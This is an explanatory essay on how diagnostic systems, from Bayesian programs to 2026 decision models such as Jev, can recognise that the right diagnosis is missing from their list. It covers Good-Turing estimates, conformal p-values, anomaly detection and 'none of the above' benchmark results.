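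The program chose among seven categories. Six were diseases, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis, and the seventh was "non-specific abdominal pain", which doctors used when they found no apparent cause. Of the 304 patients in the trial, 149 ended up with that diagnosis. The program gave it 137 times and was right 136 times. Overall, the program correctly diagnosed 279 patients, or 91.8%, while the most senior clinician to see each patient was right 79.6% of the time.

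"Non-specific abdominal pain" was a residual category that worked like any other disease on the list. It had a prior of about one half, and the team could get its likelihoods by counting how often past patients in the category had each symptom. A residual category can have excellent statistics if it contains enough past patients.

Eight other patients did have conditions outside the list, such as bleeding ovarian cysts and a perforated bowel cancer. They needed urgent surgery, and the program couldn't diagnose any of them because it had no category for their conditions. Eight out of 304 is 2.6%, which would have been a reasonable prior for an eighth category called "other". But eight patients with such different conditions are too few to estimate how often patients in that category have, say, vomiting. Hasman notes that the program covered only a limited set of diagnoses, so its usefulness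 depended on a clinician first judging whether to give it the patient's data.

Non-specific abdominal pain is still a very common diagnosis. *How Does Nothing Show Up When I'm in So Much Agony?* cites a review that found it in 22% to 44% of cases of acute abdominal pain. *Nonspecific abdominal pain (NSAP)*, a ten-year analysis from a hospital in the east of England, covers 1,171 such patients, half of whom stayed a day or less. These figures are good for the category as a whole, but the category mixes different conditions. Tago, Katsuki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Clear and New Definition of Non-specific Abdominal Pain*, warn that it may include various rare diseases that need early identification. A dangerous disease that accounts for one case in a thousand barely affects the averages, so a system that relies on them will predict a short stay even for patients who have that disease.

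### Counting the kinds seen only once

The prior for U is easier to estimate than L, at least for a clinic with good records. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out how in the 1940s, at the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park. Their estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a kind not seen before is:

chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases so far

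Suppose a clinic has confirmed diagnoses for 200 patients, and ten diseases appear in the list only once. The estimate is 10 ÷ 200, or 0.05, the prior that U had above. This makes sense because exactly ten of the 200 patients have a disease that would have been new to a clinic that had seen only the other 199. If the next patient comes from the same population, one in twenty is a fair guess for the chance that their disease is new to the clinic.

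The method needs no assumption about how common each disease is, but it does need the cases to be independent draws from one unchanging population, or at least exchangeable, which means that any ordering of the same cases is equally probable. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee from exchangeability alone for a slightly larger number, (kinds seen once + 1) ÷ (cases + 1), which is 11 ÷ 201 here. For any chosen threshold, the chance that both the next case is of a new kind and this number is at or below the threshold is at most the threshold.

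Xie and colleagues use it to fix a flaw in programs that output a set of likely answers with a stated chance, say 90%, of containing the right one. These programs usually choose only among answers they have already seen. In one of the paper's examples, the right answer is new in half of all future cases, so the set can contain it at most half the time. When the paper's method can't rule out an unseen answer, it adds a "joker" to the set to stand for all unseen answers.

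The Good–Turing estimate can be wrong in several ways. In an epidemic, for example, patients may arrive in clusters with the same disease. Few diseases will then appear exactly once, and the estimate will be too low. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that when successive observations tend to repeat, this error may not shrink, however long the record gets.

The estimate is also less accurate when records are short. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at a little over 0.6 divided by the number of cases. For 200 patients, the typical error can be as large as about 0.056, which is bigger than the estimate itself. For 20,000 patients, it falls to about 0.006, so the estimate is accurate enough to tell 5% from 10% but not one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains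 that no method gets the ratio of the estimate to the true probability right for every possible population, even with unlimited data. Getting it right requires an assumption about how quickly the probabilities of the rare kinds fall.

For a diagnostic system, though, the most serious problem may be the clinic's records. The estimate counts a disease only if someone identified it. If doctors recorded "A" for every patient with some undescribed disease, those patients add nothing to the list of diseases seen once, and the records will look complete. The estimate also treats a disease as new if it is new to the clinic, and such a disease is usually already in the textbooks.

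Even a perfect estimate would supply only the prior, which is the same 5% for a patient with textbook signs of A as for one whose results fit nothing on the list. The system still needs L to tell those two patients apart.

### Leaks in diagnostic networks

Designers of larger diagnostic systems have long had a practical way to allow for causes they left out. Many of these systems are networks that link diseases to findings, usually by a rule called the noisy-OR. Under this rule, each disease present has its own chance of causing a finding, and the finding is absent only if they all fail to cause it. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* describes such models as routine in medicine.

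A plain noisy-OR makes a fever impossible in a patient with none of the listed diseases. So designers add a leak, an extra cause that is always present and stands for everything outside the model. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) defines the leak probability as the chance of the finding when all the explicitly modelled causes are absent. With a leak, the rule becomes:

probability of the finding = 1 − (1 − leak) × (the product, over every disease present, of the chance that it fails to cause the finding)

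If A causes a fever 80% of the time and the leak is 0.05, a patient with only A has a fever with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.81. For a patient with no listed disease, the probability is 0.05. Unlike L, the leak can be estimated by counting cases, because many patients with a fever turn out to have no listed disease.

Leaks handle a stray symptom well but an unknown disease badly. Each finding has its own independent leak, whereas a disease can cause several findings together. Suppose a patient has five findings, each with a leak of 0.05. The chance that all five leak at once is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose one patient in a thousand has an unlisted disease that causes each of the five findings 80% of the time. The chance that a patient has it and shows all five is 0.001 × 0.8⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. So the network underestimates the probability of the unlisted explanation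 by a factor of about a thousand, and it will tend to attribute the findings to some listed disease that accounts for three or four of them.

### When somebody thinks of a new explanation

Sometimes a colleague suggests the missing hypothesis, or a journal describes it. Philosophers call this awareness growth. A standard Bayesian system cannot take the new hypothesis into account, because it has already divided all its probability among the old ones, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

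Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate the problem with a food inspector. She assumes that each dish from a careful kitchen has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella, and each dish from a careless one 20%. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. The probability of this is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 3 in 10,000 for a careless one, so the results multiply the odds that the kitchen is careless by more than three million. But both probabilities are tiny, and it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. She should be able to take this idea seriously based on the tests she has already done.

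The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for adding a new hypothesis, called reverse Bayesianism. The rule lowers the probabilities of the old hypotheses by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so the ratios among the old ones stay the same. If the invented system has A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, and someone suggests a condition C that should get 0.2, then A falls to 0.72 and B to 0.08. A is still nine times as probable as B. This seems right, since merely hearing about C is not evidence for either A or B over the other.

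The food inspector's case shows how the rule can fail. Suppose she gives contaminated strips a prior of 1% and splits the rest equally between a careful and a careless kitchen. After five positives, the probability of contaminated strips is about 98%. If the strips were contaminated, the tests give no information about the kitchen, so it is still equally likely to be careful or careless. Her overall probability that the kitchen is careless is therefore about 51%. Adding the contamination hypothesis has reduced the odds of a careless kitchen from three million to one to almost even.

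A defender of the rule can answer that her old hypotheses were "careful kitchen, working strips" and "careless kitchen, working strips", and that the odds between those are still more than three million to one. Wenmackers and Romeijn set the example up this way, and on their terms the answer is correct. But she hadn't thought about the strips, and she wants to know whether the kitchen is careless. The rule is safe when the new idea is only a rival to the old ones, as C is to A and B, but it fails when the new idea changes what the old evidence means. If someone suggests that the laboratory swapped two patients' samples, the nine-to-one odds between A and B should move back towards even.

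The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) adds two counterexamples based on one of theirs. Romanovskiy still thinks the rule is useful as one part of a more general procedure, because it changes existing beliefs as little as possible. It seems sensible to use the rule this way, keeping the old ratios by default and checking whether the new idea affects the evidence behind them.

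### Newcomers that fit too well

Keeping the ratios doesn't settle how much probability the new hypothesis should get. Wenmackers and Romeijn's answer, open-minded Bayesianism, brings back the catch-all. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood stay in the equations as symbols with no values. This makes most results impossible to evaluate, but the unknowns cancel out of any ratio between two listed hypotheses. In the "silent" version, the system leaves out the catch-all and calculates everything on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is true. They suggest using the silent version while evidence comes in and switching to the vocal version when a new hypothesis arrives, so that the new hypothesis can take its prior from the catch-all's share.

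Suppose that for the invented patient U has a prior of 0.05, and a colleague thinks of C, which gets 0.01 of that 0.05. The results have a probability of 0.3 under C, far higher than under A or B. Among the listed conditions, A now has a probability of 0.55, C has 0.39 and B has 0.06. The old results have raised C from about 0.01 to 0.39, which is the sort of support the food inspector wanted for her contaminated strips.

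*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that an open-minded system may fail to learn the truth if new hypotheses keep arriving, even after the true one is on its list. The system will learn the truth if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving.

Suppose a coin is fair, and the system already has "fair" on its list with a prior of 0.5. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that this exact sequence was bound to happen and that the next toss has a 90% chance of landing heads. The fair-coin hypothesis gave the sequence a probability of about one in a million, while the new hypothesis gives it a probability of 1 because it was written after the tosses. Even with a prior of one in a thousand, the new hypothesis ends up about 2,000 times as probable as the true one, and the system forecasts heads at nearly 90%. Further tosses will expose the mistake,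 but someone can then propose another hypothesis that fits those tosses too. Each new hypothesis can take half as much probability from the reserve as the one before, so the reserve never runs out. If enough tosses separate the proposals, the forecasts never settle at one half.

The philosopher John Earman had the opposite worry, that if new theories keep taking their prior probability from the catch-all, later ones will start with priors too small for them to become probable. Sterkenburg and de Heide's example suggests that a tiny prior gives no protection against a hypothesis designed to fit the data.

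They fix this by treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the system did. Its probability when it is added therefore equals its prior, and can rise only through its predictions of later data. They proved that with this change, and a limited reserve for new hypotheses, the system's forecasts of the next outcome converge on the true probabilities, with probability one, whenever someone adds the true hypothesis to the list.

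The drawback of this repair is that old evidence can no longer support a new idea. The inspector couldn't count the five positive dishes that made her think of contaminated strips as evidence for that hypothesis, and C would start at about 0.01 however well it explained the patient's results. This looks too strict for a doctor. If C was in a textbook before the patient fell ill, nobody tailored it to the results, and its likelihood of 0.3 is as valid as any other on the list. The repair makes much more sense when someone invents an explanation at the bedside to fit this one patient. Sterkenburg and de Heide also concede that in a normal inquiry, people wouldn't keep accepting new hypotheses for no reason, and would look for them when the current ones fit badly.

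### Should a system hold some probability back?

This leaves open whether a system should reserve a definite probability for the unknown before anyone has thought of a specific further possibility. Many philosophers who write about awareness growth think it should not. Steele and Stefánsson treat probabilities as relative to the possibilities that a person is aware of at the time. On that view, "0.9 for A" means 0.9 supposing that the patient has A or B, and the system leaves the probability of other conditions unspecified. Richard Bradley asks on what basis anyone could choose a probability for prospects they know nothing about. Romanovskiy argues against giving the catch-all either a prior or a likelihood, and concludes that the arguments for always including a catch-all fail.

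De Canson disagrees, pointing out that people can know a lot about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. Someone who receives a wrapped book may only be able to think of novels and poetry, but if the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, "something else" may well be the most likely answer. A physicist who knows that many past theories have failed has a reason to doubt the current ones, even with no replacement in mind. Conversely, a person with no training in physics may have heard the names of two rival theories and have no idea how to divide probability between them, although neither is a catch-all. So the difficulty of assigning a probability is a matter of degree and isn't unique to catch-alls.

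I think the clinic example shows that she is right about the prior, since the eight patients in Leeds and the diseases seen only once provide the sort of indirect knowledge she describes. Her examples help less with L. Knowing that a friend has unusual taste helps us estimate how likely "something else" is, but not how heavy the parcel should be if it is something else, and a diagnosis depends on clues like the parcel's weight.

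Still, a system doesn't always need a value for L. When A and B fit the results well, a prior of 0.05 keeps u below 0.1 whatever L is, and the system can treat for A. When they fit badly, the choice between treating and referring depends on whether L is above or below about 0.03, which is easier to judge than the value of L. Leaving U out to avoid that judgment has the same effect on the patient as setting u to zero. The philosophers who reject a number for U can rightly reply that acting as if u were small is no evidence that it is small, but they would then need to give the system another way to choose.

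## How can a system notice that none of its hypotheses fits?

The invented patient's results had a probability of 0.009 under A, but that number alone can't show whether A fits. If A produces 111 equally common patterns of test results, each has a probability of about 0.009, and a patient with any of them is typical. Suppose instead that 99% of patients with A share one pattern, 0.9% have this patient's pattern, and 0.1% have rarer ones. The probability is still 0.009, but only 1% of patients with A have results this rare or rarer.

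Now suppose the record is longer, with 30 independent yes-or-no findings, each of which takes its usual value in 80% of patients with A. Under A, any particular record with six unusual findings has a likelihood of about 3 in 10 million, even though 57% of patients with A have six or more unusual findings. A system that raised an alarm whenever the likelihood fell below a fixed level would flag nearly every patient with a long record.

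The system needs a tail probability instead, which statisticians call a p-value:

p-value under h = the probability that a patient with h would have results at least as strange as these

The p-value is 1 with the 111 equally common patterns and 0.01 in the other case. Somebody still has to decide what counts as strange, and there are several ways to do that.

### Checking a model against its own simulations

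Bayesian statisticians often run a posterior predictive check. The system draws a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, simulates a new data set from it, and repeats this thousands of times. It then compares the simulated data with the real data on a summary number T, which the analyst chooses so that large values mean a poor fit. The p-value is the share of simulations in which T is larger than in the real data.

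The system in the fair-coin example considered only two probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.7. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, its odds were 4,800 to one in favour of 0.7. But if it simulates 100 tosses from that posterior, it gets 55 heads or fewer only about 0.13% of the time. This mismatch shows that something is wrong, even though the posterior puts nearly all its probability on 0.7.

The result depends on the choice of T. In the sequence whose runs keep doubling, 21 of the first 63 tosses are heads. That is exactly the number expected if the chance of heads is always one third, so a check on the number of heads finds no misfit. But the sequence switches between heads and tails only five times, while 21 heads and 42 tails in random order would switch about 28 times, so a check on the number of switches would reveal the misfit.

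Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend choosing the test statistic T to expose the errors that would spoil the conclusion an analyst cares about. They assume that every model in social science is false, and that enough data would reject any of them. One of their models assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every American state. Graphs showed that it fitted badly, so they let the effect vary by state, without ever calculating the probability that either model was true. They found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

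Some Bayesians object that such tests don't belong in their framework, where evidence only shifts probability between hypotheses. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can write down every hypothesis that might be correct, and that a tail probability can count against a model before anyone has a better one. By 1900, for example, physicists had good reason to doubt Newtonian physics, partly because of Mercury's orbit, though they didn't yet have relativity. I find the reply convincing, at least for a system that has to decide whether to trust its own list of hypotheses.

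There is also a dispute about power, the chance that a check will expose a false model. A posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it, which can make a bad model look better than it is. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence for a model unless a false model would probably have produced a low one.

### Comparing a patient with past cases

A posterior predictive check for A relies on the system's own figures for how often A causes each finding. A conformal p-value uses real patients instead. The system gives every case a strangeness score, and then calculates:

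p = (1 + the number of past cases at least as strange) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of past cases of the condition. If a clinic has 199 past cases of A and one of them is at least as strange as the new patient, p is 2 ÷ 200, or 0.01.

If the new patient has A and is exchangeable with the 199 past cases, they are equally likely to hold any place when all 200 are ranked by strangeness, so their chance of landing in the top two is 2 in 200. This holds for any distribution of results and any scoring method, provided nobody used the 199 cases to develop the score. A bad score may make patients with unlisted conditions look ordinary, but it doesn't cause extra false alarms.

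Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of past cases a clinic might have collected. With 199 cases and a cutoff of 0.01, about one clinic in twenty would wrongly reject more than 2.3% of its patients with A. They offer a stricter p-value that keeps the rate of wrongful rejections at or below the cutoff for a chosen share of clinics, but it sometimes misses more outliers.

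The system can repeat the calculation for every listed condition and keep those with a p-value above, say, 0.05. They form its prediction set.

| p-value under A | p-value under B | Prediction set | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.01 | A | Fits A only |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | A and B | Fits either |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | Empty | Fits neither |

An empty prediction set suggests that none of the system's hypotheses fits, though the posterior for one of them could still be 0.9. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) illustrates this with a standard classifier that separates two groups of points. When given new points far from both groups, it confidently assigned most of them to one group.

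The BCOPS method scores a case by how much it resembles a listed class compared with the whole batch of new, undiagnosed cases. At a 5% cutoff, a patient with condition A has at least a 95% chance of having A in their set, and the same is true for B. BCOPS gives no similar guarantee that a patient with an unlisted condition will get an empty set.

Rare diseases on the list cause a further problem. With n past cases of a disease, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a system with fewer than 19 cases can never reject that disease at the 5% level. If the list includes even one such disease, no patient will get an empty set.

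### What anomaly detectors measure

Machine-learning researchers call the search for strange inputs anomaly detection, or open-category detection when the inputs belong to categories missing from the training data. Thomas Dietterich made the subject a theme of his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) distinguished "known unknowns", which a system can reason about explicitly, from "unknown unknowns", which its models leave out.

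His group at Oregon State University had trained a program to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups to monitor water quality. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, but the program assigned every image to one of the 54 groups. This happened because the last step in most image classifiers, called softmax, spreads all the probability over the known classes, as *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) explains.

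The group tried rejecting images when the program's confidence was low. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the program rejected over 20% of the insects it should have recognised and accepted over 20% of the novel objects. Dietterich therefore proposed putting a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier, to reject any input whose anomaly score is above a threshold. Such a score can measure several things:

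- how far the input is from the nearest training examples
- how few random splits of the data it takes to separate the input from the rest (a method called an isolation forest)
- how badly a network trained to compress and redraw familiar images redraws this one
- how low the classifier's highest raw score is, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random novel case gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, reports a test with 80 known image classes and 20 novel ones. An isolation forest applied to a neural network's learned features scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. The best method, which used the network's highest raw class score, reached 0.72.

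He explains this with the "familiarity hypothesis". An elephant looks novel to a network trained without elephants because the elephant's head activates few of the features the network has learned. The network doesn't respond to the trunk and tusks themselves. A network that was trained on elephants will therefore treat an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant, since none of its features respond to the wings. Similarly, a diagnostic system of this kind might fail to flag a patient as novel who has every sign of disease A plus one that A never causes.

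### Setting a threshold without labelled unknowns

Ideally, a designer would set the threshold by looking at the scores of unlisted cases, but nobody has labelled any. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, a paper from Dietterich's group, use two samples instead. One is clean, with known categories only. The other is an unlabelled mixture in which a share α of the cases are "aliens" from unknown categories. If α is known, the scores of the aliens follow by subtraction:

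share of aliens below a threshold = (share of the mixture below it − (1 − α) × share of the clean sample below it) ÷ α

Suppose 10% of the mixture are aliens, and 95% of the clean sample and 86% of the mixture fall below a threshold. The share of aliens below the threshold is then (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95) ÷ 0.1 = 0.05, or 5%. Flagging every case above the threshold would therefore catch 95% of aliens and wrongly flag 5% of known cases.

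Dividing by α magnifies errors. If the true figure for the mixture were 87% instead of 86%, the threshold would miss 15% of aliens instead of 5%. With α at 1%, the same error would be multiplied by 100. Liu and colleagues proved how many cases are enough to be 95% sure that the detection rate falls no more than five percentage points short of the target. Their formula requires about 315,000 cases in each sample if aliens make up 10% of the mixture, and about 35 million if they make up 1%.

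These figures are very conservative. In simulations with 1% aliens and a target of 98%, the method detected 71% of aliens on average with 100 cases per sample, and 93% with 10,000. On six standard datasets, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

The proof requires α, or at least an upper limit on it. If the limit is too high, the guarantee still holds but false alarms increase. Overestimating α by a percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. The proof also assumes that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. This is reasonable for a stream, where most of the unlisted insects found next year will belong to species that are there this year. It fails for a disease that emerges next year, because no patient in the mixture had it. The guarantee therefore covers only unlisted diseases that are already present among the patients.

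### Tests with diseases left out of training

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested outlier detection on photographs of skin conditions. They treated the 26 most common conditions as known and 199 rarer ones as outliers. They included 68 of the rare conditions in training as examples of outliers. The final test had 1,192 cases of the known conditions and 937 cases of 65 other rare conditions that had been left out of training.

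| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No rare conditions in training | 0.72 |
| 68 rare conditions in a single "reject" class | 0.76 |
| 68 rare conditions in separate classes, with their probabilities added up | 0.79 |
| Five models combined | 0.83 |

Separate classes probably helped because rare conditions have little in common. AUROC was still rising as Roy and colleagues added more rare conditions to the training data. But even the combined system was unreliable. At a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group (known or unknown), it misclassified 61.4% of the other.

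Other medical studies report much better figures for easier tasks. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports that a system distinguished 50 brain scans from 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images with 99% accuracy, but leaves harder cases, such as brain CT scans, to future work. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* reports an AUROC of 0.95 on clinical scans, and a detection rate of about 91% with 5% false alarms, but the anomalies it names are hip implants and radiotherapy applicators. *An explainable unsupervised learning approach for anomaly detection* reports an AUROC of 0.917 for separating normal from abnormal images of the cornea at an outside site. Listed diseases look abnormal too, so separating normal from abnormal images isn't the same as finding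 an unlisted disease.

Some newer tests are closer to the clinical problem. *CLASP* (2026) treats normal chest X-rays and pneumonia as known, and X-rays with other findings as unknown. *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* excludes whole classes of abnormal cells from training, including blasts, the immature cells that can indicate leukaemia.

### Why most alarms may be false

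Suppose a detector catches 80% of patients with unlisted conditions and raises false alarms for 5% of the rest. If 1% of patients have an unlisted condition, then out of 10,000 patients:

- 100 have an unlisted condition, and the detector flags 80 of them.
- 9,900 have a listed condition, and the detector flags 495 of them.

That makes 575 alarms, of which 80 (about 14%) are correct. An alarm raises the probability of an unlisted condition from 1% to 14%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.2%. For the invented patient, 14% is still below the threshold of about 23% at which referral becomes better than treating for A.

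The same detector looks very different in other settings:

| Patients with an unlisted condition | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 20% | 80% |

Rare conditions made up about 20% of the cases in the skin-image collection that Roy and colleagues drew on, but 44% of their test set. A detector that does well on that test may produce mostly false alarms in an ordinary clinic. Cutting false alarms helps more than catching more cases. If 1% of patients have an unlisted condition, reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the share of correct alarms from 14% to 45%, while catching every case raises it only to 17%.

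Bates and colleagues proved that a standard procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, can limit the expected share of false alarms when a system tests many patients at once. To keep that share at or below 10% among 1,000 patients, the procedure flags k patients only if each has a p-value of at most k × 0.0001. With 199 past cases, the lowest possible p-value is 0.005, so the procedure flags nobody unless at least 50 patients have that value. If ten patients have an unlisted condition and about five others reach the minimum by chance, it flags nobody. The clinic would need a much longer record to find the ten.

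### An unlisted disease that looks like A

All these methods look for unusual results, so they are weakest when an unlisted disease produces ordinary ones. Suppose a disease M, missing from the list, causes exactly the same pattern of findings as A. Any rule that flags 5% of patients with A will also flag 5% of patients with M, so an alarm doesn't help distinguish the two diseases. For a patient with M, the prediction set will usually contain A, and the posterior for A may be close to 1. An overall detection rate can hide this weakness, because a detector that catches 80% of unlisted cases could be catching all the conspicuous ones and almost none that resemble A.

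Sometimes the data do contain a difference, but the system has discarded it. A network trained to separate A from B may not learn the features that distinguish A from M. Dietterich reports that networks map many novel images onto the clusters of known classes. He expects models trained on much broader data to help, since they learn more features.

Better features can't help if known and unknown cases produce the same findings. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that perfect detection is impossible when known and unknown cases overlap. They prove that it may be impossible to learn a reliable detector even when the two never overlap, because any finite sample of known cases is compatible with infinitely many boundaries. Learning becomes possible under extra assumptions, such as a minimum distance between known and unknown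 cases. Brain scans and holiday photographs are probably far enough apart to satisfy that assumption, but A and M are not.

Weather stations have a similar problem. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) studies rain gauges blocked by dust or debris. A blocked gauge reports zero rain, which is also the most common correct reading, so no test of that reading alone can reveal the fault. The dissertation's methods compare each gauge with its neighbours, but existing methods struggle when a dust storm blocks a whole cluster. For a patient with M, the equivalent of a neighbouring gauge is another test that distinguishes A from M, and the system has no particular reason to order one if it is already confident in A.

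A system can sometimes detect a missing hypothesis by looking at many patients together, even when each one looks typical. Dietterich describes change-point detection, which compares a recent batch of cases with the batch before it. If M spreads, the clinic may see twice as many apparent cases of A as usual. The method works only after enough cases have accumulated, and a doubling could also mean that A itself has become more common.

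## Do medical AI systems recognise that the right diagnosis is missing?

Older diagnostic programs had a built-in list of diseases. Many newer medical AI systems are language models whose training text covers thousands of diseases, and whoever asks the question supplies the list, for example by giving the model a patient's notes and four diagnoses to choose from. Researchers can therefore create a missing hypothesis by removing the right diagnosis from the list.

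This test is easier than recognising a disease that medicine hasn't described, because the model was probably trained on text about the missing disease and only has to recognise that the options don't include it. A good result would be weak evidence about how the model handles unknown conditions, but a bad result is worrying.

### Two ways to run the test

Suppose a multiple-choice question describes a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen and a scan showing an inflamed appendix. The options are appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), pancreatitis and diverticulitis.

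In answer replacement, the researcher keeps the other three diagnoses but replaces "appendicitis" with "none of the above", which becomes the correct answer. In optional abstention, the researcher keeps all four diagnoses and adds a fifth option, "abstain". Appendicitis is still correct, so a model should abstain only if it would otherwise probably get the question wrong.

A model that always chose "none of the above" would get full marks under answer replacement, so the test needs a comparison with questions where that answer is wrong. Optional abstention also needs a comparison, because a model that abstained at random would make fewer errors without being more accurate on the questions it answered.

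### Models that can only choose from a list

Decision models, also called "System One" models, take a description of a case and a question with a fixed list of answers, and return a probability for each answer. They can't give an answer outside the list, and they don't write text or give reasons. The company TypeSafe announced the first popular one, Jev, in September 2026. A month later, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of such models in law, cited an index that listed more than 170 of them.

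Decision models are fast and cheap. *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) found that Jev typically took 0.41 seconds per case and cost about three cents per thousand cases. GPT-6 Sol, a large language model from OpenAI, took 6.5 seconds with medium reasoning and cost $5.54 per thousand.

Their other attraction is the probabilities. TypeSafe trains Jev to be calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, a profile of the company's head. But *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) found that Jev tends to be overconfident, with its average probability for its top answer exceeding its accuracy on 20 of 22 datasets.

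Even perfect calibration on complete lists wouldn't carry over to incomplete ones. Suppose the answers a model gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time when the right answer is on the list, but one list in ten lacks it. If the model is just as confident on the incomplete lists, those answers will be right only 72% of the time across all lists.

The probabilities over the listed options always add up to 100%, so, like the invented patient's posteriors, they don't show when all the options fit poorly. Asking the model about each option separately can avoid this. Suppose it gives a 9% chance that the patient has A and a 1% chance that the patient has B. These add up to only 10%, which suggests that something is missing. Rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 90% and 10%, which removes that sign.

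In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried separate questions and did divide by the sum. This still helped to identify Jev's more reliable answers. When Jev chose directly from the list, about 80% of its answers with a probability of at least 0.90 were right. With separate questions, 90% to 97% were right, though far fewer answers reached 0.90. The method made another model, D3-27B, worse at ranking its answers. Du and colleagues didn't test whether a low sum reveals a missing diagnosis, which seems an obvious next test.

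### When "none of the above" is correct

Du and colleagues ran both tests on 23 model configurations: two versions of Jev, ten similar decision models and eleven language models. None of them could reason before answering. For the language models, the researchers wrote the start of the answer and recorded the probability that the next word would be each option label.

The replacement test used 2,382 questions from four datasets. Each question had four or ten options. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 configurations. The table shows some of the results.

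| Model | Accuracy with the right answer listed | Accuracy after replacement | Accuracy after replacement on questions first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13 | 77.6% | 65.6% | 70.1% |
| Jev-1.14 | 77.7% | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| D3-27B (decision model) | 82.5% | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT (language model) | 82.3% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical language model) | 72.1% | 51.1% | 54.8% |
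| MedGemma-4B-IT (medical language model) | 59.3% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 67.0% | 77.4% | 86.7% |

The last column is the most informative. Jev had answered these questions correctly when the right answer was available, but it chose a wrong answer about 30% of the time when it wasn't. Picking appendicitis from a list only requires it to fit better than the other options, whereas rejecting the whole list requires judging that none of them fits well enough. Models that are good at comparing options are not necessarily good at rejecting them all. D3-27B and Gemma4-31B-IT started about five points ahead of Jev and ended up level with it.

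The improvement in two models is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks. Both seem to have a general tendency to reject the options they are given, which helps when "none of the above" is always correct. In the other test, where the right answer was always available, Kev-4B still abstained on 24% of questions and GLiNER2.5-Decide on 60%. GLiNER2.5-Decide was also right on only 25% of the original questions.

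Models may also have lost some marks unfairly. If a question asks for the best treatment and the researcher removes it from the options, the second-best treatment may be a reasonable answer. In ordinary exams, "none of the above" is rarely correct, so a model could reasonably start with a low prior for it. Neither point justifies choosing pancreatitis for a patient whose scan shows an inflamed appendix.

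### An abstain option that hardly helped

Du and colleagues tested optional abstention on 2,501 questions from six datasets. The two versions of Jev abstained on about 4.5% of questions, averaged across the datasets. Their accuracy on the questions they still answered was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher than their original accuracy on all the questions.

Even that small gain came from dropping harder questions. On the questions Jev still answered, it did slightly worse than it had on the same questions without the option to abstain. D3-27B abstained on 2.9% of questions, and its accuracy fell.

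The published counts also show that at least 256 of the 260 answers Jev-1.13 withheld came from two large datasets in which it was normally right about 95% of the time. At least 157 of the withheld answers would therefore have been correct. Another dataset, MedXpertQA, has 130 difficult exam questions with ten options each. Jev was right on only a third of them, but it abstained on at most four.

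This may be partly excusable, because the task in one of the two large datasets is to give a patient's diagnostic code based on excerpts from admission notes, which may sometimes be too vague to determine the code. But a doctor who relied on Jev to flag its likely errors would have been given mostly correct answers to review and almost none of the hard questions.

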